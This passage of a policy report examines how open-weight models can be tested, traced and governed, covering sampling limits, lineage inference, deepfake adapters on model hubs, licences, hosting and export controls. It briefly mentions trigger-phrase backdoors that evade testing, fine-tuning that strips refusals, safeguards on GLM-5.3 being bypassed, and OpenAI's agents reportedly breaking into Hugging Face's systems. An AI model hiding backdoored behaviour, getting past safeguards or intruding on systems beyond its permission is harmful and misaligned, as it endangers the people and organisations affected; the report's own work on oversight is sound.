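One in 1,000 of the site's 2.96 million models is still 2,960 models, and the sample had only a 0.1 per cent chance of including any particular one. If just ten models on the site were dangerous, testers would have to sample about 766,000, more than a quarter of the site, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

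The limit also assumes that the test detects the fault whenever it is present. If the test misses half of the faulty models, the limit doubles to about 6/n, or 1 in 500 for the same sample. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase will pass almost any general test, and testing a larger sample of models doesn't help.

Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. TamperBench showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it didn't measure how often this happens to ordinary users. Testing a random sample of 1,000 published fine-tunes would estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, the share that have lost their refusals. Regulators could use that estimate to decide whether accidental damage calls for a rule or just a warning in the instructions.

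Testers can also draw models in proportion to their downloads, so that the limit applies to downloads instead of repositories. This is closer to what users encounter. However, automated downloads would distort the sample, and small embedding models would make up most of it unless the testers excluded them first.

### Choosing which models to test

For rare and serious dangers, testers have to go looking. Each way of choosing finds some problems and misses others.

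| How testers choose | What they are likely to find | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| By downloads | Faults that affect many users | New, powerful models; harmful ones with few users |
| By capability | Dangerous skills close to the frontier | Weaker models that somebody has specialised for one kind of harm |
| By family | Abilities and weaknesses that derivatives inherit | Behaviour that fine-tuning added; models whose parents nobody knows |
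| By reported harm | Misuse that is already happening | Harm that nobody has traced to a model |
| At random | How common a fault is | Almost every rare fault |

Capability alone is a poor guide to which models need testing. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. None of these models would rank near the top for hacking skill or scientific knowledge, so a programme that tested only the most capable models would miss them.

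Police and child-protection groups can find such models by working backwards from the images. Other harms leave fewer traces. Someone who loses money to a phishing email can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Reports also come only after the harm has happened, when people have already copied the weights.

Choosing which models to test by family is most cost-effective when the danger comes from a model's capabilities, because derivatives usually keep the abilities of their base model. Testers should therefore start with a deep test of each new base model near the frontier, harsh enough for the results to represent the whole family. They can then test a random sample of derivatives to measure how often fine-tuning damages refusals, and they should reserve some money for models that turn up in reports of harm. This still leaves gaps, but it would cost millions of dollars a year instead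 of billions.

### Working out a model's family from the model itself

Testing by family requires knowing which family a model belongs to, and most uploaders don't provide that information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face have a declared base model and 7.1 per cent have declared training data. Some of the others have no base model because they were trained from scratch. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that only about two-thirds of models have a description page, so uploaders probably left out the base model in many cases.

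Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that nobody checks the declarations that do exist. An uploader can leave the field blank, make a mistake or lie. Counts of derivatives that depend on the field, such as the 151,448 for Qwen, are therefore more likely too low than too high.

Researchers can instead infer a model's provenance from the model itself. They have to establish that two models are related and then work out which one came from the other.

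*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models are related without access to their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative often continues a sentence with the same word as its base model. The test gives both models the same prompts, counts how often their next words match, and compares that rate with the rates for models known to be unrelated. A rate clearly above that range suggests shared ancestry.

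*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the paper's own collection, this test found 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, giving a recall of 91.3 per cent and a precision of 99.3 per cent. That would be strong evidence in a dispute over two models, but the same error rate is a problem across a whole hub. Comparing 2.96 million repositories with 100 possible base models takes 296 million comparisons, which would produce about 123,000 false links.

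Similar answers can also come from distillation, which doesn't copy any weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) distinguishes distilled models from those that inherit weights, using patterns that training leaves in the weights. On the paper's benchmarks, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and pruned descendants from both unrelated and distilled models. In a small trial on public models, it correctly sorted ten Llama 2 models into three related and seven unrelated.

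### Which model came first

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two related models is the parent. To identify the parent, Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. They treat each model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and each fine-tuning run as a step away from the parent.

When different people fine-tune the same parent model for different purposes, the two resulting children usually lie in unrelated directions from the parent, close to a right angle apart. The angle at each child, between the directions to the parent and to the other child, is narrower because the way to the other child leads back towards the parent. If the two fine-tuning steps are equally long and exactly at right angles, the angle is 90 degrees at the parent and 45 at each child. To decide which of two models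 is the parent, the method compares the angles at both and picks the model with the wider one.

The method was correct in 95.3 per cent of parent–child decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. A variant that uses only the strongest patterns of change identified the original base model in all 16 families. Telling a parent and child apart from two siblings was harder, with an accuracy of 82.4 per cent. The whole analysis took about eight hours on one chip, or under three minutes per model, although the number of comparisons would rise steeply in a family the size of Qwen's.

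This test took its model families from declarations on Hugging Face, the same unverified information the method is supposed to replace. Mistakes in those declarations could make the method look better or worse than it is. The method also needs the models' weights and assumes that somebody has already established which models are related.

Accuracy falls when the tester doesn't have the weights. Ogawa and colleagues' method uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and models derived from it inherit the increase. If one model shows this increase on the same examples as another, plus one further set, it is therefore probably the other's child. On 25 small family trees, the method identified 74 per cent of parents, compared with 17 per cent or less for random guesses. But the tester needed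 the actual training examples, a list of every task used for fine-tuning, and a family with no missing members, and few auditors of a public hub will have any of these.

Merged models are hard to place in any such tree because they have two or more parents. Ogawa and colleagues leave them out, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls methods that reconstruct lineage from declared links unreliable for merged models.

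Even an imperfect family tree is useful when testers find a weakness in a base model. Ogawa and colleagues cite research showing that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models do. Testers can use the tree to see whose models probably share the weakness and warn those developers. Somebody still has to test the derivative to find out what fine-tuning changed.

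### Can AI do the auditing?

Automation has already made file scans more useful. A scanner that wrongly flags about a quarter of harmless files would produce 25,100 false alarms per 100,000, and people would soon stop reading them. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, steps through the instructions in a Pickle file without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then checks from the context whether each instruction is a normal part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones, a rate of 700 per 100,000.

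The team assembled that set itself, so the scanner may do worse against attacks nobody has thought of yet. While building it, they found a way to redirect a harmless-looking reference in the file to a dangerous command. An existing scanner, ModelScan, missed this every time.

An AI model can also audit another model's behaviour by questioning it, varying the requests and grading the answers. The computing could be cheap, since AISI's runs with Claude Opus averaged $0.85 per million tokens. At that rate, an AI auditor that used 10 million tokens per model would cost $8.50 each time, or about $380,000 for the 44,400 most-downloaded repositories. Running the audited models would cost extra, but the total would still be far below the $20 million for the network attack.

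Most of the effort would then go into checking false alarms. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a serious fault, and the AI auditor catches every one but also wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of the others, as DITTO does with files. Among 44,400 models, it would flag 44 correctly and about 310 wrongly. People would have to re-examine about 350 models, seven in eight of which would have no serious fault. A medium-sized team could manage that, though it is more models than AISI evaluated in two years. A real auditor would probably make more mistakes, because behaviour is harder to judge than the instructions in a file.

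Missed faults are a bigger worry, since a clean result discourages anyone from looking again. If one AI system audits every model, it will miss the same kinds of fault in all of them. An auditor that never tests in Tamil will miss a fault that appears only in Tamil, whether it audits one model or 44,400. Using several different auditors and planting models with known faults among those being audited would give some idea of how much they miss.

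Audits run by AI could make shallow behavioural tests affordable for tens of thousands of models, about as many as the Open LLM Leaderboard would have reached had it stayed open. Specialists would still have to decide what counts as dangerous and confirm serious alarms.

### Models that no programme sees

These numbers cover only published models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own records has no reason to upload it, and fraudsters have good reason to hide theirs. Adapters are especially easy to keep private because users can store them on a laptop and load them only when needed. Casper and colleagues note that researchers find it hard to track even how far open models have spread, let alone how people use them.

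Hub-wide scans, leaderboards and random samples all miss private derivatives, and results from public models don't carry over to them. Finding no faults in a sample of 3,000 repositories puts an upper limit on the fault rate among public repositories, but the rate among private derivatives could be much higher, because people who modify a model for a crime are more likely to keep it to themselves. Provenance methods can't help until someone has a copy of the model or can at least query it.

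A worst-case test of the base model can show roughly how dangerous an unseen private derivative could be, within the limits of its testers' effort. Only the effects of these derivatives can reveal how many exist and what people are doing with them.

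## Who can act once a model is in circulation?

Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but sites that host models can still delete harmful versions, companies that run models can refuse customers, and police can pursue people who use models to commit crimes. Each sees only part of what happens between a model's upload and the harm it causes, and few measures affect a copy on a private computer. Researchers have traced this process most closely for image models that make deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or videos of real people.

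### Deepfake models on the hubs

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched for such models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models. They began with all the Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". At the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters, usually trained to reproduce one person. Model descriptions and guides suggested that about 20 photographs were enough to train one, and according to one tutorial it could be done in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

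The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular versions of two image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 imitated an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those imitated a woman. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so they judged each model's purpose from its name and description. Their count is probably too low, since uploaders had reasons to be vague.

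Deepfake models made up 18 per cent of the Civitai sample and 4 per cent of the Hugging Face sample. The hubs' rules may explain part of the difference. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown in it. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but not the models that could make them. The two samples weren't strictly comparable, though, because the Civitai sample included only adapters.

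Civitai also relied on its uploaders' honesty. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), it seemed to send a model for manual approval only if the uploader had declared that it represented a real person or a minor. It let users offer money for models and images they wanted. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer found 323 deepfake requests among 4,847 posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Some were for explicit images, which Civitai's policy forbade.

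Civitai was stricter about sexual images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised to make them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. A hub can evidently keep out much of what it looks for, but it can't stop people from sharing the same models elsewhere.

### What Civitai's ban achieved

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, the firms that handle card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted celebrity models under pressure from these firms. At the same time, Tensor.Art restricted pornographic content, including lawful images that depicted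 no real person.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but users had begun copying them as soon as they expected a ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Nobody could find these by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name, but a separate website identified each one and linked to it.

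The reporter traced the copies with a spreadsheet from the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. The spreadsheet listed the deleted models and their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Hugging Face could compare new uploads with such a list and block exact copies automatically. But even a trivial change to a file gives it a different hash, so this would stop only people who upload the file unaltered.

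It is also unclear whether Hugging Face's rules cover these models. Hawkins and colleagues think its consent rule does, while 404 Media found no rule that explicitly forbids models of real people, and the company didn't answer its reporter's questions. A complete ban on models of real people would affect satire, since two of the reposted models imitated Vladimir Putin.

A later study shows that deleting models did little to keep them from determined users. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from 41 days in early 2026 on a 4chan message board where people ask strangers for fake sexual images. Through these posts and the guides linked in them, they found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all of the links went through a single archive site, and 99.6 per cent of the models on it had first appeared on Hugging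 Face or Civitai. The original hub had deleted 63 per cent of them at least once, but all were still available.

The hubs could therefore have stopped almost all of these models at upload, and by the time they deleted them it was too late. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should focus on preventing publication. Screening every model would take a lot of work for a site that receives 2,500 new repositories a day, but a hub could start with the most active uploaders. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had posted the 34,439 celebrity models. One account had posted 975 of them, while half had posted only one each.

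Newer methods can make many sexual fakes without a model of a particular person, because general models can edit or animate a single photograph directly. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the board, and about 56 per cent showed people who weren't famous. That share is approximate because their software for recognising celebrities was right 88 per cent of the time in a test. A ban on celebrity models wouldn't protect a student whose classmate has one photograph and a general video model.

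### Warnings and licences that get lost

Most people who download a derivative have no criminal purpose, but they may not know about its weaknesses. A model card, the description page attached to a model on a hub, is supposed to tell them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

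| What the model's page included | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The 75 per cent figure overstates how much the cards say about safety. The researchers searched for safety-related keywords, and many of the cards they found gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content. These cards didn't say which tests the developer had run or what kinds of requests had broken the safeguards. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

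Many cards also did not say which other models had influenced the training. A model trained on another model's answers may have picked up that model's refusals and faults. Chae and colleagues call this hidden heritage. It makes it hard for a hospital choosing a model to know which models' safety tests are relevant.

The study didn't compare base models with their derivatives, so it doesn't show how often a warning survives fine-tuning and reposting. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that documentation gets shorter with each round of modification, which suggests that many warnings are lost. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original, so at least two people in a row have to pass the warning on.

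Chae and colleagues propose machine-readable safety information that hubs would automatically pass on to a model's derivatives. This would place almost no burden on legitimate users. But a hub can do this only when the parent model is known, and fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face have a declared parent.

Licences could in principle have more force than warnings, because some forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the restriction. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found licences of this kind on 12.1 per cent of Hugging Face models, compared with 61.5 per cent under ordinary open-source licences. But application developers often drop restrictive terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into 140,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found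 that developers had done this in 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, by choosing a more permissive licence.

People often fail to meet even the simplest licence conditions. The common MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use but require people to pass on the licence text and credit the author. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 95.8 per cent of the models it checked under such licences didn't include the text. Where a model did come with a complete notice, only 5.75 per cent of the applications built on it kept the notice. Most of this is probably carelessness, but it still creates a legal risk for honest companies, which may find they never had valid permission to use a model.

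A developer faces further problems in enforcing a use policy. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, and that it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards don't mention the policy, and most models have an Apache licence that leaves little room for such restrictions.

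Gated downloads would help with the first problem. Users have to log in and accept the terms before downloading the weights, so they can't easily claim they never saw the terms. The developer also learns who has a copy. But anyone who downloads the weights can repost them without the gate, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

### Which models need a host?

Companies that run models for customers can do more than a hub, because they are involved every time a customer uses the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that such companies are often in the best position to act against misuse. How much misuse they can act against depends on which users need a company to run the model for them.

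The main limit on running a model at home is memory. As a rough rule, the weights need

gigabytes of memory = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

People who run models at home usually store each weight in about 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Running the model also takes some working memory beyond what the weights occupy.

| Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Where it can run |
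|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Most recent laptops |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 117 billion, like gpt-oss-120b | 59 GB (the published file is 65 GB) | One data-centre chip, or an expensive workstation |
| 1 trillion, like Kimi K2.5 | 500 GB | At least four Nvidia H200 chips |

Only about 1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads are of models with more than 100 billion weights, which nearly always need a data centre or very expensive equipment. Most of the others would run on a good personal computer, compressed if necessary. Very few downloads are therefore of models that need a host, but those models account for a much larger share of actual use and probably an even larger share of the most dangerous capabilities.

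People who make deepfakes mostly don't need a company to host the model. Cui and colleagues report that SDXL, a popular image model in the Stable Diffusion family, runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and that the video model Wan 2.1 needs 24. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have made it easy to run compressed language models at home, where no cloud company can see them.

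How much a host can see depends on its service. An inference provider can filter requests and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only rents out chips knows who pays and how many chips they use, but it usually doesn't look at what runs on them. Someone with the necessary skill can therefore avoid an inference provider's filters by running even a very large model privately on four rented H200s, which cost $14 an hour at the $3.50 per chip-hour used in earlier estimates.

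Customer checks by cloud companies would make misuse harder. The US government once proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models, but the rule never took effect. It would have missed most misuse, since running a finished model or removing its safeguards takes far less computing power than training one. Checks strict enough to catch a $500 fine-tuning job would require students and small companies to prove who they are and perhaps what they are doing.

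The simplest way to avoid a host's safeguards is to use a less careful host, possibly in another country. Gomes warns that strict rules without a good legal alternative push people towards such services. As evidence, he cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows how readily people ignore inconvenient rules at work, but it doesn't measure how many criminals would change hosts.

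A host also has to be willing to act. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's closed model, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. xAI ran the model on its own service and could have blocked such requests from the start.

Some American politicians want to restrict Chinese models by targeting the companies that host them. In September 2026, according to the law and national security website Lawfare, there were proposals to make companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A hosting ban would affect American businesses that rely on Qwen or Kimi, but anyone with a suitable computer could keep using a downloaded copy.

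### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open models, but only if they target chokepoints, the places in the supply chain that are hard to avoid. A published model file isn't a chokepoint, because anyone can copy it across a border.

The Washington think tank FDD (2025) lists four chokepoints for slowing China's AI development: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. These matter most before a model exists. Controls on them can delay the next Kimi or GLM model but can't affect versions people have already downloaded.

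Chips also get past export controls. Gomes cites an American criminal case over a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. DeepSeek trained R1 while American controls restricted its access to chips. The controls may still have delayed DeepSeek, since nobody knows what it would have released with unlimited chips.

Governments can also control the weights of a closed model, at least until somebody publishes or steals them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The government isn't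 currently enforcing the rule, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

A third possibility is to control access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and says it left cloud companies uncertain about their own position. The legal basis is unsettled because the weights never left the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a model a question and gets a reply.

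*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the order's withdrawal after less than three weeks as a sign that such controls are hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. The availability of those models may have contributed to the withdrawal, but Anthropic had also strengthened its safeguards by then.

The US government could go further and treat publishing model weights as an export. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The rule also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models, and most of the burden would fall on American researchers and companies.

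### Product rules and criminal law

Laws can also apply to what people do with a model, regardless of where they got it. A company that sells a medical tool built on a fine-tuned Qwen model can be identified and located, and it has something to lose. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make companies that deploy modified models pay for the harm they cause. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that puts a derivative model in a product may therefore be liable for its defects, even if the hobbyist who posted the derivative for free is not.

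Liability gives a company that fine-tunes a model a reason to repeat the safety tests, since the earlier results may no longer hold. It also raises costs for small firms, and those that can't afford the tests or the insurance may use a large developer's hosted model instead. It has no effect on anonymous fraudsters who don't sell a product.

The police, the courts and the services that offenders rely on can still act against deliberate misuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors as well as the models. It also reviews American federal law and 63 state laws. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images after a report, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The Act therefore also covers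 images made with a model on a private computer, but only if someone posts them on a platform that obeys American law and the victim finds out.

Victims often don't find out that someone has made fake images of them. Cui and colleagues found that pictures of people who weren't famous rarely left the thread where they were posted, whereas fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads. Several state laws also make it a crime to create such images but don't clearly define who the creator is. Ding and colleagues point out that the term could refer to different people in the supply chain. A prosecutor might have to decide between the person who asked for the picture, the stranger who made it and whoever trained the adapter.

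Still, a few successful prosecutions could matter, because Cui and colleagues found that a small group of producers kept the 4chan board going and taught newcomers. The most active producer made 780 of the 24,105 fakes. Criminal law also places little burden on legitimate users, because it punishes the harmful act and does not restrict the model.

Nobody has measured what share of all harmful cases each of these actors could stop, so the second column below gives the closest available figure or description.

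| Who can act | What they can reach | Easiest way around it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | Almost all public derivatives at upload; no private ones | Reposting under another name or on another site | Hubs may also remove satire, research models and lawful adult content |
| Developers, through use policies | About a fifth of the 500 most-downloaded models | Leaving out or ignoring the terms | Small, apart from legal uncertainty |
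| Inference providers and cloud companies | The largest models: about 1% of downloads, but much more of actual use | A careless host, or a smaller model at home | Identity checks and less privacy |
| Export authorities | Chips, closed weights and hosted access; no published copies | Smuggling, or models from other countries | Foreign customers and researchers lose access |
| Courts, through product liability | Businesses that sell products using a model | Private or anonymous use | Testing and insurance, especially for small firms |
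| Police and prosecutors | Offenders they can identify | Anonymity and foreign jurisdictions | Very little |

### Reporting harm back to the model

Every actor in the table could do more with good information about which models cause harm. The incident-reporting laws in the EU and the American states mainly apply to the developers of the largest models, who are poorly placed to report on derivatives. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of a published model can't trace a particular misuse to its source. A hub that receives a complaint, a provider that closes an account or a police officer who seizes a computer is more likely to know which derivative was involved.

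Chae and colleagues propose structured reports to hubs, which could then restrict models that repeatedly turn up in documented cases. Such a report would be most useful if it included the file's hash, so that other hubs and hosts could look for copies. The report could also go to the base model's developer, who could warn other users and take the case into account before the next release. A rival or an angry user could file a false report to try to get a harmless model removed, so hubs would have to check reports and let uploaders appeal.

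Investigators can sometimes identify the model family from the harmful output. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to identify the most likely source model for images and videos. It attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan. The researchers could not independently confirm these attributions, and they excluded photographs that AI had only partly altered because the detector often classified them as real. Phishing emails give investigators even less evidence of which model produced them.

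Even correctly attributing content to a model family doesn't identify the derivative that produced it or the person who used it. Stable Diffusion and Wan also have many lawful users, so a hub can't simply delete them when it learns that they are used for much of the abuse.

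## Should governments restrict open weights or prepare for their spread?

Hardly anyone in this debate openly calls for a complete ban on open weights, and several defenders of openness accept safety tests before a release. It is harder to decide what a government should do when a test finds a dangerous ability, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Governments can realistically prepare for many of the cyberattacks such models could enable, since developers can often repair software within weeks, but preparation may not be realistic for biological weapons.

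### Restricting publication

The main argument for requiring permission to publish weights, or for forbidding it above a certain level of capability, is that publication can't be undone. While nobody knows how dangerous a model is, a developer can hold it back and still publish it later. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points to American licensing systems that could serve as templates, such as the certification of new aircraft types and the staged approval of medicines. Under both, a company has to satisfy a regulator before it exposes the public to the risk.

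Few people defend a full ban. The August 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Astral Codex Ten, concludes that nobody has admitted to leading the opposition to open weights. Some American officials were reportedly considering a narrower ban that would stop US companies from using Chinese open models. Dario Amodei rejected that idea in a July statement for Anthropic, arguing that people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) also argues for mandatory safety tests that treat Chinese models like all others.

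Whether mandatory testing restricts open weights depends on what happens after a bad result. The developer of a closed model can add a filter and try again, but an open-weight developer can't rely on one and has to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Applying the same test to everyone could therefore limit the capabilities of open models only. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good but doesn't explain what should happen to the others. Astral Codex Ten found this ambiguous, since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. That same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits.

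An American limit would not bind Chinese developers, so it could stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor while Moonshot published a better model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too.

There is a little evidence that Chinese developers will hold back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But accepting a two-week delay is much easier than cancelling a release, and Z.ai still published the weights in August. Anthropic's researchers later got past the safeguards in most of their attempts.

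Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator has to act before the first upload. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), says restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. The American experience so far supports the concern about large companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's review of new models as a licensing system in practice. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Start-ups can't easily follow rules they haven't seen, and they are at a disadvantage to large companies that can afford staff who talk to officials every week.

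### Are weights protected speech?

In the United States, a licensing law could also fail in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. This would protect a developer who wants to publish weights only if weights count as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. People don't read the 117 billion numbers in gpt-oss-120b to learn OpenAI's views, for example. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On that view, the government could require a licence for publishing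 a dangerous model's weights, but a paper explaining its algorithms would probably remain protected.

An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", though it concedes that this is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Preventing a pandemic would surely be a compelling interest. Requiring a licence for every model above a compute threshold might still fail, because the rule would cover many harmless models. A limit on one specific ability that testing had shown to be dangerous would be easier to defend.

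Gomes calls the constitutional barriers genuine, a stronger claim than the legal writing supports. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still considered the question open in October, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. American courts generally expect a permit system for speech to have clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. A licence that depended on an unpublished framework would lack clear criteria.

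### Opening models in tiers

The tiered scheme of Özcan and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, would make a model more open as its developer demonstrates its safety. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* compares restricted access for high-stakes uses to the rules for medical databases, but says that applying the principle to AI would require careful new design.

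Thinking Machines Lab has adopted a version of this for its own models. It asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then picks the most open option that the evidence supports. The second question makes timing part of the decision. A model that can exploit a common software flaw might be too dangerous to publish in April but acceptable in October, once most users have installed the fix.

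Tiers depend on tests to decide when a model moves up, and those tests are immature. RAND's review found that only one of 37 open model families had undergone a worst-case test. CFG itself expects a framework to take time and describes progress so far as scattered. A regulator can correct excess caution later but can't undo a premature release. Models in the intermediate tiers may also leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

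These are good reasons to expect errors, but removing the tiers wouldn't prevent those errors. Developers would still use the same weak tests to decide whether to publish, and they wouldn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

### Keeping weights open

The broadest defence of open weights is NVIDIA's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying frontier developers' prices for every task. They add that companies can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that researchers can examine a model's behaviour and develop safeguards.

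Some of these benefits are well documented. Anyone may host an open model, so providers compete on price, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing (Manhattan Institute, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers that companies in many sectors benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Mishcon de Reya lists professional uses that suit open models, including analysing sensitive data and running authorised security tests. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

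The signatories also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June is an example, because it affected every customer at once, while people with copies of open models could keep using them. Astral Codex Ten makes a more political version of the argument, that people who own their AI are freer than people who rent it from a company that can change the rules, and that this will matter more as AI becomes part of everything they do.

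Open weights spread the ability to use AI more than the ability to build it, though. According to the same post, someone who downloads a model can run it but lacks the enormous computing power needed to improve on it the way a frontier laboratory can. Open models also create new dependence, since so many derivatives build on Qwen. Amodei's main fear about concentrated power concerns authoritarian governments. A model that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army would be dangerous regardless of what anyone else publishes.

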